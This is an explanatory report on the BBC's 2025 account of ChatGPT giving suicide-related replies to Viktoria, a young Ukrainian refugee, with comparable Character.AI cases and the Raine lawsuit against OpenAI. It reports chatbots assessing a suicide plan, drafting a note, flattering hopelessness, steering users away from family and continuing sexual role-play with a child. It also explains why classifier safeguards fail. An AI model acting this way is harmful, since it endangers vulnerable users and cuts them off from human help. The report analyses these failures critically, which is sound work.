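# ChatGPT's suicide advice to Viktoria: the BBC's 2025 report and comparable cases

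## What ChatGPT was supposed to do when a user was suicidal

Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call 111 or contact Samaritans in the United Kingdom. The online directory Find a Helpline lists local services in Poland, Ukraine and elsewhere. Anyone in immediate danger should contact emergency services.

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers messages in ordinary language, which the American company OpenAI has run since November 2022. On 6 November 2025 the BBC reported that ChatGPT had assessed a suicide method for Viktoria, a young Ukrainian refugee in Poland, without directing her to help. She did not act on the advice and later received care. In other cases, some fatal and some the subject of lawsuits, people have also told a chatbot about suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. People use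 ChatGPT for mental health support, although OpenAI did not build it for that purpose. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots for such support.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model writes ChatGPT's replies. It takes all the text so far, including the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any hidden instructions from the developer, and computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. The program picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The replies don't come from a script or a list of approved answers. The same question can get a different answer when asked again, and everything earlier in a conversation affects the probabilities.

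The model at first gets its probabilities from training on a vast body of writing, where it learns to predict the next fragment. At this stage it can continue a text but converses poorly, so developers add a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two replies to the same message and mark the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a score. In the standard version, the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher, and this stage produces much of its patience and warmth.

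Training on human ratings also encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. The ratings capture what people liked, which is not always what did them good, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that reward models trained on human feedback favour agreeable replies. The harm is usually minor, such as too much praise for a weak essay, but agreeing with someone who has lost hope can confirm the hopelessness. A skilled clinician acknowledges the patient's pain and also gently questions the distorted thinking that comes with it. Ratings for pleasantness reward the acknowledgement far more reliably than the questioning.

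Commercial motives could push the same way, since a company may want users to like its product and keep talking to it. In its statement *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI denied that it aimed to hold people's attention, but it also listed sycophancy among the problems it was still working on.

### The layers of protection

A safeguard is any training, filter, product feature or human review meant to stop a chatbot from harming a user. OpenAI uses several, so that one may catch what another misses. Its August 2025 statement is the fullest account of them from that summer, but some of the safeguards it lists had only just been introduced, so an adult using ChatGPT in July, four months before the BBC's report, had less protection than it describes.

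The first safeguard is training. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive language when a user mentions self-harm. Adults had this protection in July, but they did not yet have safe completions, which are replies that withhold the dangerous part of what a user requests and still help where they safely can. OpenAI introduced that method with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August as the default model (the one that answers unless the user chooses another). In either model, safety training makes a dangerous reply less likely but cannot rule it out.

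OpenAI also uses classifiers, which are separate programs that read messages and flag those that show a given risk. Its system automatically blocks replies that the classifiers identify as contrary to the safety training. Protection is stronger for minors and people who have not logged in than for logged-in adults. OpenAI did not say when it introduced this system but presented it as established, so it was very probably running in July. The company also admitted that some content had not been blocked when it should have been, usually because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

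Part of that difficulty comes from how rare dangerous conversations are. In a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI compares the search for them to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test finds every sick person and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of healthy people, it will still flag about a hundred healthy people for each sick one. A developer who makes detection less sensitive to reduce these false alarms will start to miss dangerous conversations.

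In August 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT was trained to refer people who expressed suicidal intent to 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and Find a Helpline elsewhere. It said this logic was "built into model behavior", so a model that failed to detect the danger would also fail to offer the helpline. Anthropic's rival chatbot, Claude, has a classifier that triggers a crisis banner, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, who surveyed the industry in early 2026. Such a banner can appear even when the model misreads the conversation. OpenAI also mentioned reminders to take a break during very long sessions, but in October it listed these among its recent additions, so ChatGPT may not have had them in July.

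OpenAI described no process for sending conversations to human reviewers when users might harm themselves. It said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. When it detected a user who was planning to harm other people, it sent the conversation to a small trained team, which could ban the account and, if the threat was imminent, refer the case to the police.

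There is a serious argument against sending police to suicidal users. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that forced rescue is often fraught, especially for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear being committed to a psychiatric ward. The argument is weaker against review by a counsellor, who could read a conversation without sending anyone to the user's home. In July 2025, an adult who described a suicide plan to ChatGPT had no published assurance that anyone would see it. Protection depended on the model and the classifiers that checked its replies.

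### What OpenAI's own rules required

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It consists of rules, each with a rank that determines who may override it. Many of the rules come with sample replies that follow or break them.

The Model Spec version of 11 April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), which applied that July, forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm. The rule had "platform" rank, so neither users nor companies building on the model could switch it off. The model had to convey that the user was not alone and that people and services could help, and it had to advise seeking immediate help if the user was in imminent danger. When a user in one sample asks for information on suicide methods, the compliant reply is to refuse, express concern, suggest talking to a trusted person or a professional,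 give the 988 number and advise people outside the United States to check with local health services.

A companion rule on mental health conversations ranked lower, and users could override it. Under this rule the model should acknowledge feelings without judgement, encourage further support where appropriate and offer crisis services, ideally ones near the user. OpenAI warned against giving unrealistic reassurance, normalising harmful behaviour or pretending to know what the person was going through. It marked these sample replies to a suicidal user as violations: a curt referral to a therapist and a hotline, a cheerful reminder of the great things in life, and a change of subject.

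The model was also never supposed to "change or quit the conversation". Breaking off may abandon a person at the worst moment, which Saltz and Leibowicz argue can itself be a harm. But staying may keep someone typing when they ought to be talking to another human being, so it helps only if the conversation leads them towards other people. OpenAI also conceded in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

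In these rules, OpenAI did not tell the model to ask directly whether the user was thinking of suicide, or to find out how close the danger was. The sample replies go straight to sympathy and referral, with a conditional sentence about immediate danger. A separate rule required the model to try to prevent imminent real-world harm once it had identified a dangerous situation, but without overstepping, for example by claiming to call the police.

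OpenAI revised the Spec on 27 October 2025, ten days before the BBC's report. The company said the changes made longstanding goals more explicit, including closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk and respect for users' real-world relationships. The section on self-harm now also covered possible delusions and mania, according to a post by OpenAI's Jason Wolfe quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. A new section dealt with patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot at the expense of other people, duties or wellbeing. In this version, OpenAI (2025) gave both the new section and the duty to prevent imminent harm "root" rank, the highest. In December it added further rules for users aged 13 to 17, while adults stayed under the general rules. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care over self-harm and over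 requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) used a comparison of the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. If that is right, the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm still stands.

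The new guidance on context may matter most for a suicidal user. OpenAI now wants the model to use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what a person intends. If someone spoke of suicide last week and asks an ambiguous question today, the model should presumably interpret the question in light of that earlier conversation. It may not do so in practice, because the Spec describes intended behaviour. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

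### What clinicians expect of a first response

Clinical practice goes further than OpenAI's rules did in July 2025. Crisis hotlines use a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which members of the public can also learn. The helper asks the person directly about thoughts of self-harm and any plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. One person Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots might take on this role, asking questions and directing people to care without posing as an emergency service. That seems a fair standard, since it requires no more of a chatbot than a trained member of the public could do.

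The questions also establish urgency. Suicidal risk runs from a passive wish to be dead, through active ideation, planning, intent and preparation, to an attempt. A person can move in either direction within one conversation. Clinicians use tools such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to structure their questions. They also consider past behaviour, the strongest predictor, which a chatbot usually has no information about.

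Even so, nobody predicts suicide well. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Some specialists distrust risk labels altogether, because someone labelled low risk may act on suicidal thoughts soon afterwards, and a high-risk label can lead to needless harm in an institution. Asking about urgency is useful for deciding how quickly to bring in help.

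Safe messaging is professional guidance on talking about suicide without raising the listener's risk. It advises speakers to give no details about methods, to avoid presenting suicide as a solution or as inevitable, and to talk about help and recovery. Journalists and teachers follow it with audiences they cannot see. There is even more reason to withhold information about methods in a private conversation with someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. Clinicians try to limit an at-risk person's access to the means of suicide, often as part of a safety plan. The helper and patient write this plan together, and it also lists warning signs, ways of coping, supportive people and emergency contacts. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a helpline number alone is not a safety plan.

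How a person is referred also matters. In a "warm handoff", the helper connects the person directly with the next service. The primer cites research that found this significantly more effective than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That research involved human helpers and young patients, and it is unclear whether a chatbot can do anything equivalent. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. A chatbot may therefore be the only place where a person mentions suicide, and just adding a phone number to the end of a message is a weak response.

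Clinicians working with OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, while marking at random would produce agreement about half the time. Because experts disagree about some replies, a standard for judging real conversations should keep to the basics and leave out tone and wording. OpenAI's April 2025 rules already required the model to withhold information on means of suicide, point the user towards other people and refer them to services. Asking directly about suicide and assessing urgency come from clinical practice, so a reply that lacks only those two falls short of good care but does not break OpenAI's rules.

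1. Ask directly. When messages suggest suicidal ideation, even indirectly, the chatbot asks in plain words whether the person is thinking about suicide.
2. Assess urgency. It asks whether there is a plan or an intent to act, and treats immediate danger as an emergency.
3. Withhold information on means. It supplies none, does not assess or compare anything the person proposes, and never endorses suicide, whatever reason the person gives for asking.
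4. Involve other people. It encourages contact with someone the person trusts and does not offer itself as a substitute.
5. Hand over to a service. It names a crisis service that the person can reach from where they are, helps them make contact, and does not break off the conversation in the meantime.

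## Viktoria's conversations and what the BBC reported

The BBC made Viktoria's story public on 6 November 2025 in *I wanted ChatGPT to help me*. The reporters had investigated several cases in which chatbots advised young people on suicide, gave them false health information or role-played sexual acts with children. They interviewed Viktoria and her mother, Svitlana, and obtained transcripts of some of the conversations.

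### From Ukraine to Poland

Viktoria was 17 when she and her mother moved to Poland after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The move separated her from her friends, and her mental health suffered. At one point she was so homesick that she built a scale model of the family's old flat.

Viktoria began sharing her worries with ChatGPT about six months before she first discussed suicide with it, which puts the start at around January 2025. She told the BBC that its replies were friendly and informal, which she found amusing. Over the summer she relied on ChatGPT more and more, writing to it in Russian for up to six hours a day.

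Six hours a day with ChatGPT suggests emotional reliance, but it doesn't show whether heavy use contributed to Viktoria's decline, resulted from it, or both. Someone who is ill, lonely or out of work has more time for a chatbot and fewer people to talk to. Viktoria's health was worsening over the same period. She went into hospital, and her employer dismissed her. The hospital then discharged her without access to a psychiatrist.

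In July she started discussing suicide with ChatGPT and asked it about a method. She says the replies immediately made her feel worse and more likely to take her own life. She did not act on them. She showed the messages to her mother, then agreed to see a psychiatrist. By November she was receiving medical help and her health had improved. She was grateful to the Polish friends who had supported her. She told the BBC that she wanted to warn other vulnerable young people about chatbots and encourage them to seek professional help.

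The family's complaint to OpenAI also dates from July, so Viktoria's mother must have learned of the messages within about four weeks of the first conversation about suicide.

The BBC's case against ChatGPT is that its replies increased the danger Viktoria was already in and left out the help she needed. War, exile, loneliness and illness all came before the July conversations, and the BBC did not claim that ChatGPT had made her ill. The evidence that the replies increased the danger is largely her own account of how she felt, which nobody else could have observed. Her account is believable, though, because clinicians would expect replies like these to do harm. Her recovery began with talking to her mother and seeing a professional, neither of which ChatGPT had suggested.

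### The replies that failed her

Viktoria brought up suicide herself and described a plan. ChatGPT still needed to assess the urgency by asking whether she intended to act, how soon, and whether anyone was with her. None of the extracts the BBC published contains such a question, although ChatGPT may have asked one elsewhere in the conversations.

ChatGPT's most serious failure was to assess the means of suicide Viktoria proposed, listing points for and against it as if she had asked for help with an ordinary decision. The third item of the five-step standard rules this out, and so did OpenAI's own rules of April 2025. Viktoria's request was more specific than the one the model declines in OpenAI's sample conversation, and she had a plan, so the case for declining was stronger. She was also openly discussing her own death, so the model could not have mistaken her meaning, as it might with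 a veiled question.

An assessment like this does harm even if it contains no new information, because it treats the plan as reasonable to consider. Dennis Ougrin, a professor of child psychiatry at Queen Mary University of London, called the messages harmful and dangerous. He told the BBC that parts of the transcript seemed to recommend a way for a young person to end her life. He thought the misinformation could be "especially toxic" because it appeared to come from someone trustworthy, almost a real friend. Viktoria had been confiding in ChatGPT for about six months when it sent the messages.

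Viktoria told ChatGPT that she did not want to write a suicide note. It gave her a reason why she should, then drafted one for her. This exchange involved no information about means, but the third item also forbids endorsing suicide, and writing the note treats her death as settled. Clinicians regard preparation as a late stage on the way to an attempt. Here the chatbot introduced the preparation despite Viktoria's reluctance, which a trained helper would have noticed and encouraged.

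Sycophancy only partly explains the transcript. It fits the replies that went along with Viktoria's hopelessness better than it fits the note, since a purely sycophantic model would have accepted that she didn't want one. The model may have continued the direction of the whole conversation, as language models do with any text, and given little weight to her objection. The published extracts are too short to test that idea.

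Other replies left the decision to her. ChatGPT presented death as a choice she was entitled to make and promised to stay with her without judgement whatever she chose. Some of this language has a reasonable basis, since OpenAI's rules also called for acceptance without judgement and clinicians avoid scolding suicidal patients. But both the rules and clinicians pair acceptance with steps towards safety, and accepting someone's despair does not require being neutral about whether she lives. In these replies, ChatGPT kept the companionable tone that its training rewards but left out the steps towards safety. The replies may look supportive at a glance, which could also make them harder for a classifier to catch.

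ChatGPT repeatedly encouraged Viktoria to keep writing to it, and in one message told her she could write to it if she did not want to contact anyone personally. According to the BBC, it never suggested that she speak to her mother. It disparaged the way her mother would react to her death and told Viktoria that her death would matter little to anyone. These messages were the opposite of what the fourth item of the standard calls for. Ougrin said the transcripts appeared to show ChatGPT encouraging an exclusive relationship that pushed aside family and other support, which he described as vital in protecting young people from self-harm.

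Those replies were wrong about the people around Viktoria. Her mother, Svitlana, took the messages seriously and was very angry about them. She called it "horrifying" that the chatbot had devalued her daughter by telling her that nobody cared about her. Viktoria's friends in Poland also supported her.

Some replies amounted to an invented diagnosis. ChatGPT attributed Viktoria's suicidal thoughts to a malfunctioning brain and made specific claims about her dopamine and serotonin, which carry signals between nerve cells. It could not have known any of this from a written conversation. The five-step standard has no item on diagnosis, but OpenAI's rules included a warning against pretending to know what a person was going through. A doctor may well tell a patient that depression is an illness and not a character flaw, and ChatGPT came close to that in one message, but the doctor would then talk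 about treatment. If treatment isn't mentioned, a claim about a broken brain can make hopelessness sound like a medical fact.

The BBC found that ChatGPT gave no contact details for emergency services and did not recommend professional help. This breaks the fifth item, and OpenAI would find it the hardest failure to explain as a matter of judgement. The company said in August 2025 that the model was trained to refer people to help, which for a user in Poland meant the directory Find a Helpline. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, from April 2026, describes the intended behaviour more fully. It says that ChatGPT shows crisis resources for the user's location, suggests turning to a professional or someone close, and points people to emergency help when the danger is most serious. Viktoria, who had just left hospital without a psychiatrist, got none of these in the conversations that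 the BBC described.

A referral might still have gone wrong. Polish researchers found that mental health chatbots often gave incorrect emergency numbers. Wojciech Pichowicz of the University Clinical Hospital in Wrocław told Science in Poland that many apps listed American numbers when the user gave no location. Even when the user named a country, only slightly more than half gave the right number. He concluded that someone in crisis in Poland might get a number that did not work. A chatbot talking in Russian to a Ukrainian in Poland has an added risk of giving the wrong number because it cannot infer the user's country from the language, though it could ask.

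### The replies in which it refused

The BBC reported that ChatGPT at times appeared to correct itself and said that it must not and would not describe methods of suicide. This at least partly meets the third item of the standard. But a refusal is a weak response if it comes without a question about the person's safety or a way to get help.

In another message, ChatGPT tried to offer Viktoria an alternative to suicide, a plan for surviving without really living, in a passive, grey existence with no purpose and no pressure. A generous reading is that the model was trying to lower the demands on an exhausted person, and just getting through the next day can be a sensible aim in a crisis. But the reply described a bleak life as all she could hope for. Safe messaging guidelines recommend talking about help and recovery, but this reply accepted her hopelessness and addressed only what she should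 do about it.

These refusals show that ChatGPT could decline such requests in Russian, the language Viktoria used. They count against two possible explanations for its failures, that OpenAI had never trained the model to decline or that the training had no effect in Russian. The model declined unreliably, so it could refuse in one message and comply in another.

This inconsistency is less strange in a chatbot than it would be in a person. A counsellor who refuses to discuss methods has a reason that still applies ten minutes later. The model computes each reply from the text of the conversation, and an earlier refusal is only part of that text. It makes another refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

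Even a low failure rate can expose someone who writes for hours to a harmful reply. Suppose a model answers 99 per cent of risky messages safely and each reply is independent of the others. The chance that it answers 100 such messages safely is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful reply. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has published a failure rate for Viktoria's conversations. Real replies are also not independent. The model's earlier messages influence its later ones, so one harmful reply can make the next more likely, and failures may cluster.

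A single test question is therefore weak evidence that a long relationship with a chatbot is safe. A tester who put one of Viktoria's questions to ChatGPT might have received a refusal and reasonably concluded that the safeguard worked. Developers should probably also not rely on the model to recognise the danger again in every message. Once someone has disclosed a suicide plan, the system could apply stricter protection to the rest of the conversation, whatever the model would otherwise produce.

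The BBC did not publish times for the messages, so the extracts do not show whether the refusals came early or late. If they came first, the model's protections probably weakened as the conversation grew longer, which OpenAI has admitted can happen. If refusals and harmful replies alternated, chance and the wording of particular messages would be a better explanation. It is also unclear how much the use of Russian contributed.

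### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen it

The BBC also consulted John Carr, who has advised the British government on online safety. He called it "utterly unacceptable" for big technology companies to release chatbots that could have such tragic consequences for young people's mental health. He said the problems were entirely foreseeable and that governments that hesitate to regulate AI are repeating the mistake they made with the internet. He also doubted that Ofcom, the British regulator, had the resources to act quickly.

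Carr was speaking about an industry rather than the details of one transcript, and his claim that the harm was foreseeable needs other support, some of which comes from OpenAI. In the spring of 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, published in May, described a model that validated doubts, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

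About two months before Viktoria's July conversations, OpenAI had publicly described the general danger. This partly supports Carr, but OpenAI may have expected its models to sometimes flatter unhappy people and still have believed that their training would stop them from assessing a suicide plan. A company that foresees a risk also has to check whether its protections work, and the evidence on this is less favourable to OpenAI. The Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were at that time looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

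Such a search differs from the classifiers that block individual replies. Classifiers can run automatically without anyone at the company counting how often they miss something. If OpenAI was still not searching in July, it probably could not have learned about Viktoria's conversations until her family complained.

### The complaint to OpenAI

OpenAI's support team told Svitlana that the messages were "absolutely unacceptable" and a "violation" of the company's safety standards. It promised to investigate the conversation in an "urgent safety review" that might take several days or weeks. The BBC reported in November that the family had received no findings four months after the complaint. The BBC also asked OpenAI what the investigation had shown, but the company did not answer.

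OpenAI was right to promise a review, and some delay is understandable because it would have had to read long conversations in Russian and work out which safeguards had been active at the time. But it called the review urgent and estimated that it would take days or weeks. OpenAI could at least have sent the family a short interim reply saying whether anyone was still working on it.

Pressure on the people who do such work may be part of the explanation. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. It is not known whether that group handled Svitlana's complaint.

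OpenAI said in a general statement to the BBC that in October it had improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and had expanded referrals to professional help. It also referred to "heartbreaking messages from someone turning to an earlier version of ChatGPT". The phrase most naturally means Viktoria's own messages. If so, the public statement expressed sympathy for her but did not mention the chatbot's replies, which the support team had already condemned in private.

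OpenAI's reference to an earlier version of ChatGPT implies that the company had since improved the product, but it doesn't explain why the training already in place failed in July. In August, after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death, the company said that ChatGPT was already trained to direct suicidal people to professional help. The October changes may well have made these referrals more common.

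OpenAI could have used its records to find out which model answered, whether any classifier flagged the conversation, and if so, why the replies still reached Viktoria. Publishing an account of this, with her consent and without private details, would have helped many people besides her family, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million people a week appear to express suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. The company does not appear to have published any findings on the case by December 2026.

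The BBC seems to have mentioned the case only once more. Two days after the first report, *A predator in your home* included one sentence about a young Ukrainian woman who had received suicide advice from ChatGPT. Nothing public shows whether the family eventually heard from OpenAI, or how Viktoria has been since November 2025.

### How much the evidence can support

There is little reason to doubt that the replies are genuine. The BBC had transcripts, and Ougrin commented on them as a psychiatrist. OpenAI had the strongest motive and the best means to challenge the replies, but its support team accepted that they broke the company's standards. Other coverage adds no confirmation. For example, dev.ua's *ChatGPT gave suicide advice to a Ukrainian refugee* retells the BBC's story for a Ukrainian audience without new evidence.

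The evidence is limited because the BBC published only short extracts, translated from Russian and mostly from ChatGPT's side of the conversation. ChatGPT's assessment of a suicide plan would be unsafe in any translation, but the claim that it "demanded" Viktoria's attention depends more on the wording. One published message does tell her to write, but others are closer to offers of company, and a different translator might have made them sound more or less insistent.

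Journalists also choose the extracts that make a story, and nobody outside the BBC and the family can tell how typical these were. Someone who writes for up to six hours a day may exchange hundreds of messages. A few harmful replies among mostly harmless ones would still be serious failures, but they would suggest that ChatGPT's safeguard was unreliable, whereas whole days of harmful replies would suggest that it had stopped working.

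One extract is enough to prove that ChatGPT drafted a note, but proving that it never offered a crisis contact would require every conversation. The reporters wrote that they had obtained transcripts of "some of these conversations", so the safest conclusion is that ChatGPT gave no such contact in the material the BBC had. That is still damaging, because the material included the discussion of a plan, when the need for a referral was greatest.

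Viktoria's messages would add context, as would any instructions or memories stored in her account, which can influence ChatGPT's replies. They could help explain the failure but would not excuse it, because OpenAI's ban on enabling self-harm applied whatever the user wrote.

Neither the BBC nor OpenAI named the model, but the dates suggest it was GPT-4o. After OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update in the spring, it returned ChatGPT users to an earlier version of GPT-4o. GPT-5 had not been released when the Ukrainian news agency UNN listed a story about its upcoming launch on 7 August. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview recorded the week after the launch, the interviewer asked OpenAI's Nick Turley about the strong reaction when the company took GPT-4o away. GPT-4o was therefore available in ChatGPT throughout July, which fits OpenAI's reference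 to an earlier version.

Viktoria was probably using GPT-4o, but she may have chosen another model if her account allowed it. The date rules out GPT-5 and the safe completions that OpenAI introduced with it. It also makes the withdrawn April update an unlikely cause of the July replies, although Viktoria was already confiding in ChatGPT that spring and may have used that update briefly. If the model was GPT-4o, the version that OpenAI considered more balanced could still fail in these ways.

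### Juliana Peralta and Character.AI

The BBC also reported on Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who took her own life in November 2023. Her mother, Cynthia, described her as a star student and athlete who was loved, and could not understand how Juliana's life had changed within months. Cynthia spent months examining her daughter's phone. She found little explanation on social media, but she did find hours of conversations with chatbots from Character.AI, a company she had never heard of. Its website and app let users create and share artificial characters and talk to them.

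Cynthia says the conversations began innocently and later turned sexual. In messages the BBC described, Juliana told one character to stop, but the chatbot continued the sexual scene. Another character described a sexual act with her, and a third declared its love. As her mental health worsened, Juliana confided her anxieties to a chatbot. Her mother recalls it replying that the people who cared about her would not want to know how she felt.

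That reply resembles the ones that steered Viktoria away from her mother, and it carried the same danger. Cynthia told the BBC that she had been down the hallway and could have intervened if someone had alerted her. However, Viktoria was an adult using a general assistant that OpenAI had not built for emotional support, whereas Juliana was a child talking to characters on a service designed for that kind of play. The messages on Juliana's phone also cannot show everything that was happening in her life or establish why she died.

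Her family's lawsuit alleges that the chatbot drew her into a manipulative, sexually abusive relationship and isolated her from family and friends. Character.AI said it was saddened by her death and offered the family its deepest sympathies, but would not comment on the lawsuit. It also said it continued to develop its safety features.

A British family gave a similar account in the BBC's second article. Their autistic 13-year-old son had turned to Character.AI for friendship while other children were bullying him at school. His mother says a chatbot groomed him between October 2023 and June 2024. Its messages moved from sympathy to declarations of love, criticism of his parents and sexual content. Finally, it encouraged him to run away and seemed to suggest suicide. His mother had checked his computer several times and seen nothing wrong. Character.AI said it could not comment on the case.

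About a week before the BBC published its first report, the company announced that it would ban under-18s from talking to its chatbots and introduce new age checks. A ban is much blunter than training a model to respond better, but that is an advantage for children on such a service, because a child who cannot start a conversation does not depend on the quality of the replies. However, the ban depends on how well the age checks work, and it would not have protected Viktoria, who was 20.

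After the ban, on 8 January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, alleging that it preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first such suit by an American state. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies to urge stronger safeguards against sycophancy and delusional replies.

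Character.AI was meanwhile settling with families. Megan Garcia of Florida brought the best-known case. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life after months of conversations with one of the company's characters. Garcia blames the chatbot for his death, and the company denied her allegations. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that a court filing of 7 January 2026 showed a settlement between Garcia, Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan (2026) notes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Google employed both founders before they started the company and later rehired them.

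The settlements probably include the Peralta family's case, but this is unconfirmed. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* discusses Juliana among the cases behind the settled lawsuits, while *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, from a website about class actions, presents her parents' September 2025 suit as part of a wider fight that continued after January. The most recent source, MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (31 July 2026), reported that both companies had signed agreements in the Colorado suits and were waiting for judges to approve a settlement involving minors. MLex's summary does not name the families.

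The terms of the January settlements are confidential. Garcia's case ended before trial, and if the Peralta case has settled too, no court is likely to decide whether Character.AI bore any legal responsibility for Juliana's death.

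## Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Character.AI has been settling with families, but OpenAI has so far defended itself in court. The best-known case against it concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California who took his own life on 11 April 2025, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August.

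The family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed the fullest statement of their case, the *First Amended Complaint*, that October. It sets out what the plaintiffs intend to prove and quotes many of Adam's messages and ChatGPT's replies, but the family's lawyers chose the extracts, and OpenAI says they give a misleading picture.

### What Adam's parents say ChatGPT did

Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, asking about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and later asked about universities and the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he wrote that he was lonely and felt nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. In December he told it he was having suicidal thoughts. By March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, and his parents say it had become his closest confidant.

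Raine's parents allege that from January ChatGPT answered his questions about suicide methods in detail, sometimes adding crisis resources. In March and April he told it about several suicide attempts. In some replies it recognised his suicidal ideation, told him that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to, and more than once suggested medical attention. But they say it then continued much as before and advised him on hiding the signs of one attempt.

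According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised Adam not to confide in his mother for the time being, and when he wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plan and stop him, it urged him to tell no one else. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT later offered to help with a suicide note and assessed his plan in their last conversation.

The Raines blame these replies on the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They point to its memory of personal details, its humanlike warmth, its sycophancy and its tendency to invite another message. They also allege that Altman moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to get ahead of a Google event the next day, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. The allegations about the launch rely on press reports, which the Raines would have to back up with internal documents or witnesses.

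In their complaint, the Raines also criticize OpenAI's written rules. Guidelines from July 2022 required the model to refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, the first Model Spec required it to make users feel heard, offer crisis resources where applicable and stay in the conversation. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a separate section on risky situations. The Raines say that with these changes OpenAI gave up a clear ban to keep people talking.

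This argument is weaker than the one the lawyers base on the transcripts. The 2022 rule was about requests for harmful content, and it probably did not require ChatGPT to refuse whenever someone confided suicidal thoughts. The complaint acknowledges that the February 2025 rules still forbade the model to encourage or enable self-harm, so the worst of the alleged replies broke them. The lawyers also give two dates for the removal of the 2022 rule, May 2024 and February 2025. If the earlier date is right, Adam never used ChatGPT under that rule. These points do not clear OpenAI, because a product that fails to follow its maker's safety rules can be as dangerous as one that follows bad rules.

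The complaint's evidence of sycophancy includes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive and disingenuous. OpenAI was describing an update that it released two weeks after Adam's death and withdrew in spring 2025. Earlier versions may have had the same tendency in a milder form, but the Raines will need other evidence to show that.

### What OpenAI's systems flagged

The Raines say in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores both messages and images, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, totals that Fortune (2025) also reported from the original complaint.

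The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems recorded all this as it happened, but they do not explain how they obtained the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case the figures would show what OpenAI could detect, which still matters, but not what its systems recorded while he was alive. OpenAI's internal records should show whether its systems scored the messages at the time.

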